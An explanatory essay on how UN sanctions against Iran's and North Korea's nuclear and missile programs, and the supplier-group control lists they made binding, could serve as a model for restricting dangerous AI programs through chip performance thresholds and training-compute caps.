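# UN sanctions on Iran and North Korea as a model for restricting dangerous AI programs

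## What the Security Council ordered against Iran and North Korea

In 2006, the UN Security Council, a body of fifteen states responsible for international peace and security, began imposing sanctions on North Korea and Iran to hold back their nuclear and missile programs. The sanctions require every UN member to keep certain goods, money, training and services away from those programs. The sanctions on North Korea later covered most of its foreign trade. The Council lifted the sanctions on Iran under a 2015 nuclear deal. They returned in September 2025, although China and Russia deny that they did.

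The sanctions on both countries interest people who fear that some government or company will build a dangerous AI program. Such a program needs very large numbers of specialized chips, much as a nuclear weapons program needs centrifuges and uranium, and a Security Council order to withhold the chips would in principle apply to every country at once.

### Orders under Chapter VII

The Council's power to give such orders comes from Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the organization. Under Article 39, the Council determines whether there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". It can then choose measures short of force under Article 41, such as a "complete or partial interruption of economic relations", or military action under Article 42. All the sanctions on both countries rest on Article 41. Russia's ambassador stressed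 this in the first Iran debate because he did not want anyone to read the resolution as permission to attack.

The UN Charter does not define a threat to the peace. According to a commentary in The National (2026), the term was left open for flexibility; the drafters had one state attacking another in mind, and the Council later extended it to civil wars. In practice, a threat is whatever the Council votes to call one. The Council has to make this finding before it can adopt enforcement measures, according to the United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*, a guide to Council practice. The first North Korea sanctions resolution did so expressly, citing "a clear threat to international peace and security". The first Iran sanctions resolution did not use the term. In it, the Council wrote only that it was "concerned by the proliferation risks" and mindful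 of its responsibility for peace, and then invoked Article 41.

A Chapter VII measure needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto, which is a vote against by any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom). An abstention is not a veto. The Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) recounts that in March 2026 the Council condemned Iranian strikes on Gulf states by thirteen votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. The veto also does not apply to procedural votes. The next day eleven members voted to put a briefing on the Iran sanctions on the agenda, with China and Russia against and Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, and the briefing went ahead. In September a substantive proposal failed with the same eleven-to-two split and the same two abstentions.

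The verb in a resolution also affects whether states must comply. In Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, so when the Council "decides" that states shall do something, they have a legal duty to do it. When it "calls upon" them, it is usually only asking, though the International Court of Justice advised in 1971, in a case about Namibia, that whether a resolution is binding depends on its whole text, the debate behind it and the Charter articles it rests on. The first North Korea resolution, whose text appears in the United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Nuclear Test by Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2006), uses both kinds of language in a single paragraph. The Council decided that all states "shall prevent" the supply of listed goods, but only "called upon" them to cooperate on cargo inspection, in line with their own laws. China's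 ambassador told the meeting that his government did not approve of the inspections, but he still voted for the resolution, which would have been much harder if the paragraph had obliged China to carry them out.

The Security Council's binding decisions give orders to governments, and a bank or an exporter has to obey only once its own government has turned the order into national law or a licensing rule. The 2006 resolution on North Korea included dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and weapons uses, among those it banned. Argentina voted for the resolution and promised to apply all of it, but announced at the same meeting that it "did not intend to legislate the control of material for dual use".

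### How each case reached the Council

Both disputes grew out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. All members except the five recognized nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material.

North Korea first announced that it would leave the NPT in 1993. The Council responded with resolution 825, which urged it to stay, according to a fact sheet by the Arms Control Association. North Korea suspended its withdrawal, then announced it again in January 2003. The IAEA reported the matter to the Council the following month, but the Council adopted no resolution about it for more than three years. In July 2006 North Korea launched a round of missiles, and the Council responded by demanding that it suspend its missile program. North Korea then carried out a nuclear test on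 9 October. Five days later, in a meeting that took 43 minutes, the Council responded by unanimously adopting resolution 1718. It demanded that North Korea return to the NPT and decided that it must give up its nuclear weapons in a "complete, verifiable and irreversible manner". North Korea's ambassador called the resolution "gangster-like", rejected it and walked out.

Iran never left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The dispute was over its enrichment of uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium slightly for power station fuel or, if run for longer, enough for a bomb. The IAEA spent three years investigating work that Iran had not declared, and its governing board referred the case to the Council in February 2006. On 31 July the Council demanded in resolution 1696 that Iran suspend enrichment. Iran refused,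 and on 23 December the Council imposed sanctions with resolution 1737.

The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran although no one had shown that it possessed a nuclear weapon or had decided to build one. The resolution, printed in full in the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006), rests on the IAEA being "unable to conclude that there are no undeclared nuclear materials or activities in Iran". Iran's ambassador objected that his country had accepted more than 2,000 person-days of inspection, that inspectors had found no diversion of material, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) gave Iran a right to peaceful nuclear technology. He called the demand to suspend enrichment unlawful. His argument has some force as a reading of the NPT, which does not ban enrichment. But once the Council had made suspension compulsory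 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, Iran's duty no longer depended on the NPT alone. For AI, this looks like a more useful precedent than the North Korean case, since the Council acted on a capability and on gaps in what inspectors knew, without waiting for a weapons test.

In September 2026 the IAEA referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, according to *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026).

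### The resolutions

After 2006, the Security Council regularly responded to North Korean tests and launches with stricter resolutions, after weeks or months of bargaining, mostly between the United States and China. Its resolutions on Iran followed missed deadlines instead.

| Resolution | Date | Trigger | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **North Korea** | | | |
| 1718 | 14 Oct 2006 | First nuclear test | Bans on heavy arms, nuclear and missile goods and luxury goods; asset freeze; travel ban; committee |
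| 1874 | 12 Jun 2009 | Second nuclear test | Wider arms embargo; call to inspect ships at sea; panel of experts |
| 2087 | 22 Jan 2013 | Satellite launch of December 2012 | Clearer rules on seizing and destroying goods; new names on the list |
| 2094 | 7 Mar 2013 | Third nuclear test | Duty to inspect suspect cargo; limits on banking and bulk cash |
| 2270 | 2 Mar 2016 | Fourth nuclear test and a satellite launch | Duty to inspect all cargo to and from the country; first limits on coal and mineral exports |
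| 2321 | 30 Nov 2016 | Fifth nuclear test | Cap on coal exports; suspension of most scientific cooperation |
| 2356 | 2 Jun 2017 | Series of missile tests | 14 people and 4 entities added to the list |
| 2371 | 5 Aug 2017 | Two intercontinental missile tests | Full bans on exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood |
| 2375 | 11 Sep 2017 | Sixth nuclear test | Ban on textile exports and joint ventures; cap on refined oil |
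| 2397 | 22 Dec 2017 | Intercontinental missile test of November 2017 | Refined oil cap cut to 500,000 barrels a year; return of workers abroad within 24 months |
| **Iran** | | | |
| 1696 | 31 Jul 2006 | IAEA referral | Binding demand to suspend enrichment; no sanctions yet |
| 1737 | 23 Dec 2006 | No suspension | Ban on nuclear and missile goods; asset freeze; committee |
| 1747 | 24 Mar 2007 | No suspension | Ban on Iranian arms exports; more names on the list |
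| 1803 | 3 Mar 2008 | No suspension | Travel ban on named people; call to inspect the cargo of two Iranian carriers |
| 1929 | 9 Jun 2010 | Enrichment to higher levels; a newly revealed enrichment site | Ban on heavy arms sales to Iran; ban on work on nuclear-capable missiles; panel of experts |
| 2231 | 20 Jul 2015 | Nuclear deal with six powers | End of the earlier sanctions, with a procedure to restore them (snapback) |

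All ten resolutions on North Korea passed unanimously. The Council was less united on Iran. Qatar voted against Resolution 1696, Indonesia abstained on 1803, and Brazil and Turkey voted against 1929. None of these countries had a veto, so none could block a resolution.

The Council has imposed no new sanctions on North Korea by resolution since December 2017. When the United States proposed more in 2022, China and Russia vetoed new sanctions on the country for the first time, according to *Sanctions Regime on North Korea Weakens Further* (2024), a bulletin from the Polish Institute of International Affairs.

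### The parts that both regimes share

The two regimes differ in scale, but the Council built them from much the same components. Both ban the supply of listed goods and technology, along with related technical training and assistance. Both require states to freeze the assets of people and firms that the Council or its committee has designated, meaning named as targets. Both also include rules on inspecting cargo, which began as requests and became mandatory in the North Korean case. A sanctions committee runs each regime, and each acquired a panel of independent experts to investigate violations and report on them.

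The list of measures against North Korea is now much longer than the list against Iran. A United Nations table includes bans on buying North Korean seafood and statues, a limit of one bank account per North Korean diplomat, and a requirement that other countries remove North Korean ships from their registers. The sanctions on Iran focused more closely on its nuclear and missile programs, though they also covered arms and some banking and shipping.

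A committee handles the daily work of each sanctions program. The Council creates it in the resolution that imposes the sanctions (paragraph 12 of Resolution 1718 for North Korea, paragraph 18 of Resolution 1737 for Iran), and its members are the fifteen states then on the Council. The committee can add goods to the banned lists, designate more people and firms, grant exemptions, ask governments what they have done to comply, and take up reports of violations. It reports to the Council every 90 days.

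The committee decides by consensus, so any of its fifteen members can block a decision, whereas only the five permanent members can do so in the Council. The Security Council Report's *Fact Sheet on the 1718 Democratic People's Republic of Korea Sanctions Committee* (2018) describes the written procedure used for most business. The chair circulates a proposal, say to designate a shipping company, and it passes if nobody objects within five working days. A member that wants more time can place a hold on it, normally for up to six months, with up to three more in "extraordinary circumstances". A hold can therefore give the company up to nine months to move its money and rename its ships.

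A panel's mandate expires unless the Council renews it, which gives each permanent member a regular chance to end it. A committee has no fixed term, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*.

### Where the regimes stand in December 2026

The North Korean sanctions all remain in force, and the committee still functions to some degree. On 13 November 2026 it amended an entry on its list, according to a UN notice reprinted in Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026). It has had no panel since a Russian veto in 2024. Eleven governments now publish their own reports as the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), most recently *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026).

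The status of the sanctions on Iran is less clear. The UN Secretariat, most Council members and the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026) all treat the old sanctions as restored from 27 September 2025, while China and Russia maintain that they ended permanently that October. The dispute has left the committee without an agreed chair and the panel without members. On 17 September 2026, China and Russia vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, as reported in The Times of Israel's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

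### AI chips and training compute

A large AI model is a file containing billions of numbers or more. Developers produce it by training, in which a computer repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and slightly adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition, and most of these operations can run in parallel. An AI chip is a processor built for this kind of arithmetic. Developers connect thousands of them in a data center so that they act as one machine.

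Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that goes into making a model. The unit is the FLOP, one operation on numbers with a fractional part. To estimate it, multiply the number of chips by the speed of each chip, by the share of that speed that the developer achieves in practice, and by the running time. Take 10,000 chips of the kind that Nvidia, the leading designer, began to sell in 2022. Each can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. If the developer gets 40 percent of that for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the total is

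10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

With half as many chips, the same run would take about 200 days. A shortage of chips therefore slows a program down, and stops it only if the wait becomes too long to be practical. The same was true of a shortage of centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program.

This arithmetic is the main reason people who fear dangerous AI programs look to the two sanctions regimes. Their fears range from a model that helps its owner build biological weapons or break into power grids to one that its developers can't control. Border controls can't stop knowledge of how to train a model, and a finished model fits on a few disks. Chips are easier to control, because a large training run takes thousands of them, they draw as much electricity as a town, and only a handful of companies can manufacture the most advanced ones. One government's export controls bind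 only the people and goods within its reach, whereas a Chapter VII measure would bind the country that makes the chips, the one where a broker resells them and the one that hosts the data center.

The Iran resolutions are also attractive as a model because the Council tried to stop one use of a technology and leave the rest alone. Resolution 1737 banned enrichment equipment but exempted equipment for light-water reactors, the ordinary kind of nuclear power station, and low-enriched uranium already assembled into fuel for them. Someone drafting an AI resolution would similarly want to restrict very large training runs without restricting hospitals, weather services and ordinary software companies. That distinction would be harder to draw because the same chips serve both purposes, whereas light-water fuel and centrifuges look different.

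The wording of Article 39 does not limit it to nuclear weapons, so the Council could call an AI program a threat to the peace if it had the votes. Getting them would be difficult because most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese, and either government could veto a resolution against its own companies. AI also has no counterpart to the NPT, so a state building a dangerous system would not be breaking a similar promise.

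## How supplier lists became binding lists of banned goods

Resolutions 1718 and 1737 ban the supply of listed goods. The diplomats who drafted them took the lists from two groups of exporting countries, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). Until 2006, the members of each group had only promised one another to follow these lists. The Security Council made the lists binding on every UN member by citing them in its resolutions.

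### The two groups

Neither group is based on a treaty. The members agree on guidelines and a technical list, and each commits to requiring export licenses for the listed goods. A member that allows an export against the guidelines may annoy the others, but it does not violate a treaty.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. The group has 48 member governments, including the United States, Russia and China. The G7 countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987. It has 35 members, including Russia but not China, which says it applies similar controls on its own. Both groups decide by consensus, so any member can block a change to its group's list.

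The NSG writes two lists, which the IAEA publishes. The first, in the IAEA's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers*, covers nuclear material and equipment made for nuclear work, such as reactors and centrifuges. Suppliers call it the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers a demand for IAEA inspections in the receiving country. The second list covers dual-use goods. The NSG added it in 1992–1993 with some 65 items, according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*. Inspectors in Iraq had just found that Saddam Hussein's nuclear program had bought much of its equipment as ordinary industrial goods. Under the IAEA's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology*, an item belongs on the second list if it could make "a major contribution" to a nuclear explosive, to uninspected nuclear fuel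 work or to nuclear terrorism.

### How an entry works

Exporters and customs officers must be able to tell whether a shipment is on the list, and they usually can't find out what the buyer intends. The lists therefore define most dual-use goods by properties that a laboratory can measure. The MTCR's strictest controls, for example, apply to rockets that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers.

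The NSG's entry for maraging steel shows how much detail goes into this. Maraging steel is a very strong nickel steel. Manufacturers use it for aircraft landing gear and industrial tooling, and also for the spinning rotors of enrichment centrifuges. The entry covers maraging steel "capable of" a tensile strength of 1,950 megapascals or more at 20 degrees Celsius. Tensile strength is the pull, per unit of area, at which the metal breaks. For a bar with a cross-section of one square centimeter (0.0001 square meters), the threshold comes to

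1,950,000,000 pascals × 0.0001 square meters = 195,000 newtons,

which is roughly the weight of 20 tonnes. Ordinary structural steel breaks at about a quarter of that.

The entry specifies a temperature because steel weakens as it gets hotter, and two laboratories testing the same bar should get the same result. The words "capable of" matter because mills often sell maraging steel soft, and the customer hardens it by heating after cutting it to shape. According to a note, the entry covers the steel both before and after this treatment. Otherwise an exporter could ship soft bars without a license and leave the heating to the buyer. Another note exempts pieces that measure no more than 75 millimeters in any direction.

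Older editions of the list put the threshold at 2,050 megapascals, which excluded a steel that breaks at 2,000. The current edition includes that steel, so whether a resolution covers it depends on which edition the resolution cites.

### From letters to law

France sent the lists to the president of the Security Council in letters, which the UN issued as Council documents. S/2006/814 contained the two NSG lists, and S/2006/815 contained the MTCR list. The United Nations' *2006 List of items, materials, equipment, goods and technology* (2006) dates the missile document to 13 October 2006, the day before the Council voted on North Korea.

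In paragraph 8 of resolution 1718, the Council then decided that all states must prevent the goods listed in both documents from reaching North Korea. It gave the new sanctions committee 14 days to amend the lists and told it to take account of a further document on chemical and biological goods, S/2006/816. The UN Security Council's *Lists of Items Prohibited for Export* records that the committee issued its own version of S/2006/816 on 1 November. Ten weeks after the North Korea vote, the Council cited S/2006/814 and S/2006/815 again in resolution 1737 on Iran. Before the vote on that resolution, the Council's president drew members' attention to the letters from France (UN Security Council, 2006).

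Citing the lists spared the Council a technical negotiation that could have taken years, and it put states outside the groups under the same rules. About three quarters of the UN's 192 members in 2006 belonged to neither group. Malaysia, for example, had never promised the NSG that it would control maraging steel, but from 14 October it had a legal duty to keep that steel from North Korea.

Developing countries had complained for years that a club of rich suppliers was using export controls to deny them civilian technology, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty says its members should share. Now a list written by the same club had become legally binding on every country, though most had no say in it.

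Defenders of the arrangement can answer that the clubs had no power to bind anyone, and that the Council made their lists binding by a vote. Ten of the fifteen Council members in October 2006 belonged to the NSG, but the other five (the Republic of the Congo, Ghana, Peru, Qatar and Tanzania) also voted for resolution 1718. China voted for it too, although it was outside the MTCR and could have vetoed the use of the MTCR's list. The ban also covered only trade with North Korea, so a Malaysian firm could still sell the same steel to Brazil under Malaysia's own rules.

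That seems a good answer on authority, but it doesn't address the complaint about authorship, because a country outside the NSG still has no seat in the meetings where members revise the list. Such a country can only hope that the Council or the committee will examine a revision closely before adopting it.

### What was banned outright and what depended on a judgment

For North Korea, the Council banned everything on the lists from the start. For Iran, it used several tiers of restrictions, because Russia was building a nuclear power station at Bushehr and the Council had said it did not object to civilian nuclear power. Resolutions 1803 and 1929 later tightened the restrictions on Iran. The UN Security Council's *Hand-out describing implementation by States of Security Council resolutions* (2010) sets out the resulting rules.

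| Goods | Resolution 1737 (2006) | After 1803 (2008) and 1929 (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment for enrichment, reprocessing, heavy water and making fuel | Banned | Banned |
| Nuclear material, reactors and their parts | Banned, except assembled low-enriched fuel and equipment for light-water reactors | Same |
| Missile list | Banned, with one small exception | Banned |
| Dual-use nuclear list | Banned if the exporting state determined that the goods would contribute to enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water work | Banned, except for IAEA technical cooperation on light-water reactors |
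| Goods on no list | Banned if the exporting state determined that they would contribute to that work or to nuclear-capable missiles | Banned if the exporting state determined that they could contribute |

(Reprocessing means extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. Heavy water is a form of water used in some reactors that are well suited to producing plutonium.)

A state exporting exempt goods still had to follow the NSG's guidelines and obtain a right to check how and where Iran was using them. It also had to notify the committee and the IAEA, normally within ten days of the sale. The committee could approve other sales, such as medical or agricultural equipment, case by case if the goods would "clearly not contribute" to the banned programs. Approval required guarantees about the end user in the contract, a promise from Iran not to divert the goods, and no objection from any committee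 member.

The last row of the table is the catch-all clause, which covers goods that nobody thought to list or that fall short of a listed threshold. The change from "would" to "could" in 2010 lowered the standard of proof considerably. An official could then decide whether a pump was covered mainly by knowing what it was capable of, instead of needing some idea of whether the buyer would use it for enrichment.

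In both versions each government made the determination for itself. A country with a large licensing office and an intelligence service would catch purchases that a country with neither would let through, and a government that wanted a sale to go ahead could avoid making a determination. The Council took even longer to impose a general catch-all for North Korea's weapons programs. Resolution 2094 of March 2013 only called upon states to block unlisted goods that could contribute to them, and allowed states to do so. Resolution 2270 made this a duty three years later.

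### Buying below the threshold

A measurable threshold tells an honest exporter where the line is, and it tells a buyer for a weapons program the same thing. Steel or machinery slightly below the line may be only slightly worse for the purpose, and in many countries nobody needs a license to sell it. (A chip designer can likewise build to just under a published limit.)

UN Panel of Experts (2014) provides the best evidence. The panel investigated more than two dozen suspected breaches of the Iran sanctions during one mandate. Most involved attempts to buy dual-use goods, most of which fell below the control thresholds. The panel said governments continued to find such goods hard to identify.

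This shows how much depended on the catch-all. Unless the buyer was itself a sanctions target, a sale of goods below the threshold was illegal only if the exporting government had judged that the goods could help the program. The panel's evidence doesn't quite prove that Iran's buyers had switched from better goods to ordinary ones to avoid the lists. The panel saw only deals that some government had noticed, and the buyers may have wanted the ordinary versions all along, or have hidden their more sensitive purchases better.

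### Lists that went out of date

The Council cited particular editions of the lists, but the groups kept revising them, so a citation could soon be out of date. Resolution 1929, adopted on 9 June 2010, replaced the 2006 documents with newer ones, in a paragraph included in a Hong Kong Legislative Council paper on local sanctions law. For dual-use goods, the resolution cited the seventh revision of the NSG list. The eighth revision is dated 30 June, three weeks after the resolution was adopted.

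The UN took more than two and a half years to adopt the eighth revision. The Council applied it to North Korea in January 2013, in paragraph 5 of the UN Security Council's *S/RES/2087 (2013)* (2013). The committee on Iran did the same on 4 March and also updated the missile list, according to the United Nations' *Security Council 1737 Committee Updates the Lists of Items* (2013). Until then, NSG members were supposed to control the items the revision had added, while states outside the group had to rely on their own judgment under the catch-all.

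Later updates came faster for a while. In resolution 2094, the Council asked the North Korea committee for new nuclear and missile lists, which the committee supplied in April 2014, as Security Council Report's *S/2014/253* notes. The tenth revision of the dual-use list, dated November 2016, became part of both sanctions regimes in 2017. The updates then stopped. The NSG has since issued an eleventh revision, which the IAEA published, but the UN Security Council still lists the tenth revision for North Korea, along with the missile list from April 2014.

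A resolution could stay current by citing the NSG list "as amended", so that each new edition would bind every country at once. The NSG could then change the legal duties of some 145 countries outside it without a Council vote, which would greatly strengthen the complaint about who writes the lists. The same approach to missile lists would also require China to accept future editions from a group it does not belong to.

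A self-updating reference would not take effect instantly either, because each government still has to change its own licensing rules. NSG members promise to do that as soon as possible, but NRC (2014), a rule of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, added changes that the group had adopted in June 2012 and June 2013 to American regulations only in July 2014. The process took one to two years even though the United States has plenty of specialists and a strong interest in the subject.

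As a compromise, new editions could take effect after a fixed period unless the Council or committee objected. States outside the group would have time to read the changes, and no revision would need a vote to approve it. The hard part would be deciding how many members could block an edition. If one objection were enough, the list could get stuck as the present ones have.

For North Korea, the Council also went beyond the lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime. The UN records eight further lists of goods between April 2016 and October 2017, including dual-use items related to weapons of mass destruction and goods useful for conventional arms. These lists let the Council and the committee name particular goods without waiting for either group to act. In December 2017 the Council banned whole customs categories of machinery, so laboratory measurements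 were no longer needed to decide whether a machine in those categories was covered.

### Approving sales to Iran one at a time

The 2015 nuclear deal replaced the outright ban on most of the listed nuclear goods with a system of approvals called the procurement channel. Iran was going to keep a limited nuclear program and needed a legal way to supply it, and the other parties wanted to see what Iran bought.

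To allow a sale through the channel, a government sent the Council a proposal naming the goods and who would use them. The proposal then went to a Procurement Working Group made up of the states in the deal, including Iran, and coordinated by a European Union official. The group normally had 20 working days to review it, or up to 30 if a member asked for more time. If the group recommended approval, the recommendation went back to the Council and took effect after five working days unless the Council adopted a resolution to reject it. Under the old ban, by contrast, a seller needed fifteen committee members to agree to an exemption.

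Resolution 2231 also provided for newer editions of the lists, but only once the Council had adopted them. The Council adopted the next revision of each nuclear list on 1 August 2017, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Updates Lists of Items* (2017).

The channel handled only a few dozen proposals in nearly ten years, and most were approved. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and brought back its own sanctions. After that, a supplier with American customers or banks had reason to avoid Iran even with the Council's permission. *Letter dated 28 May 2025 from the President of the Security Council* (Sekeris, 2025) forwards the working group's report for the preceding half-year. The group had met five times in that period, for a total of 99 meetings, and had no proposals to review.

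This makes the channel hard to judge as a model. The procedure could handle individual sales and gave both sides a record of them, but it never had to handle the volume of an ordinary commercial market, where one exporter might want hundreds of approvals a year. Buyers with something to hide had good reason to avoid it. The working group's proposals were confidential, which protected companies but makes it difficult for outsiders to tell how carefully the members examined each proposal.

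The return of the old sanctions in September 2025 ended the channel, at least for governments that accept that the sanctions returned. Under resolution 2231, the earlier measures apply again as they did before the deal. A literal reading of this brings back the lists as the Iran committee left them in March 2013, two revisions behind those the Council had used for the channel since 2017. The committee can update the lists, but only by consensus, and two of its members maintain that the sanctions no longer exist.

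## How an AI list could define chips and computing power

A control list for AI would need entries like the one for maraging steel, each with a measurable property and a threshold. The United States has had such an entry for chips since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, has rewritten it several times, for reasons that would matter to anyone drafting a UN version.

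### Measuring a chip

The main measure in the American entry is total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length

AI chips multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total in a single step. The formula counts that step as two operations, as manufacturers' data sheets do. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number being multiplied. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824.

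The H100 processes 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, but TPP multiplies speed by bit length, so it stays the same. A manufacturer therefore gains nothing by choosing which of the two speeds to quote. The entry also excludes a higher speed that Nvidia advertises for calculations in which half the numbers are zero and the chip can skip them.

The strictest controls start at a TPP of 4,800. A buyer could avoid that threshold by linking many small, efficient chips, so the entry also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processing silicon in square millimeters. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls under the strictest controls if its density is 5.92 or more. A lower tier covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2. These thresholds date from October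 2023, and the newest American rule, from November 2026, still builds on the same entry.

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | Just under the lower tier |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 D (gaming) | 294 | 4,704 | Just under 4,800 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 (gaming) | 330 | 5,280 | Over 4,800 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 989 | 15,824 | Over 4,800 |
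| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | Over 4,800; just under a line of 21,000 for sales to China |

### Chips designed to fit under the line

The first version of the entry covered a chip only if it was both fast at arithmetic and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia kept the H100's arithmetic speed, slowed its connections to other chips, and sold the result in China as the H800. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained the model underlying its R1 system on about 2,000 H800s. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the original criteria with ones that covered the H800.

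Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, uses the same piece of silicon as the H100, about 814 square millimeters, with most of the arithmetic units switched off. Its TPP is 2,368, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9, just below the 3.2 that would put a chip of its speed in the lower tier. With a TPP of 2,400, only 1.4 percent higher, it would have needed a density below 1.6 to stay out of that tier. Nvidia almost certainly designed the H20 to fall just below both thresholds.

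The H20 was still a useful AI chip. When a finished model writes text, the chip spends much of its time fetching the model's numbers from memory, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. TPP doesn't measure memory. In April 2025 the US government nevertheless told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, citing the speed of the chip's memory and connections. This worked like a catch-all clause for a single product. The government could act quickly because, unlike a UN sanctions committee, it didn't need anyone else's consent.

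Gaming chips pose a similar problem. The American entry exempts chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers if their TPP is below 4,800. The RTX 4090, a card for video games, exceeded that limit, so Nvidia released the slightly slower 4090 D for China. At the same efficiency as data center chips, about 1,250 4090 Ds could do in 90 days what 370 H100s can. They would do worse in practice because they have little memory and slow connections. Still, the exemption depends partly on how a company markets its product. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's steel entry avoids this weakness because it uses the metal's strength, which marketing can't change.

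### Sales of the H200 to China

The United States has also raised a threshold to allow sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, ended the presumption that officials would refuse a license to export certain chips to China. They now judge applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule's examples are AMD's MI325X and the H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory. The MI325X has a TPP of 20,912, just under the threshold, so officials seem to have chosen the products first and then set the threshold to include them.

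The exporter must accept several conditions. China may receive no more than half as many units of a product as customers in the United States do. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the application must list remote users with ties to China, Iran, North Korea and five other places. These conditions resemble the procurement channel for Iran, with its checks on end users, but add a limit on quantity.

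A UN list would also need a quantity limit, because a performance threshold applies to each chip separately and doesn't restrict how many a buyer collects. Such a limit matters much more for chips that everyone may buy in small numbers than for a centrifuge part that a program should never have.

Few H200s seem to have reached the Chinese mainland, partly because of China's own restrictions. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips, and around 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter. Beijing wanted its companies to buy domestic processors. In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) judged in August that the deliveries had come too late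 for Nvidia because Chinese chips had already taken over the market.

The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in its third quarter, and said on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping them. The January rule still allows the sales, so at the end of 2026 the obstacles are Nvidia's decision and Beijing's import policy.

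### Counting the arithmetic in a training run

A list could also restrict what people do with chips by setting a compute threshold, the number of arithmetic operations in training above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents. American rules have mostly used 10^26 FLOP. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report training runs above that threshold until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and California's 2025 law on frontier models uses the same threshold.

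These laws allow the training but attach duties to it. Two proposals would instead ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a much lower threshold than the laws use. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would also regulate training above 10^21. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model and that setting the threshold too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

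To see what these numbers mean in hardware, assume that a developer gets 35 percent of an H100's top speed and trains for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. One chip then performs

989 × 10^12 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP.

Dividing each threshold by this figure gives the number of chips.

| Threshold | H100s needed for 90 days | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | About 4 | Monitoring line in Scher and colleagues' draft |
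| 10^24 FLOP | About 370 | Ban in both drafts |
| 10^25 FLOP | About 3,700 | EU law |
| 10^26 FLOP | About 37,000 | US rules |

A cluster of 37,000 chips draws around 50 megawatts and costs about a billion dollars, so it's hard to hide and few organizations can afford it. A cluster of 370 draws about half a megawatt, and renting one for 90 days costs $2 million (800,000 chip-hours at $2.50 each). Scher and colleagues say that verification is practical because frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips. That's true of frontier models, but their ban starts at a few hundred chips, and their monitoring starts at half of an ordinary eight-chip server. To deal with this, they would locate and supervise nearly all AI chips, which goes well beyond a control list.

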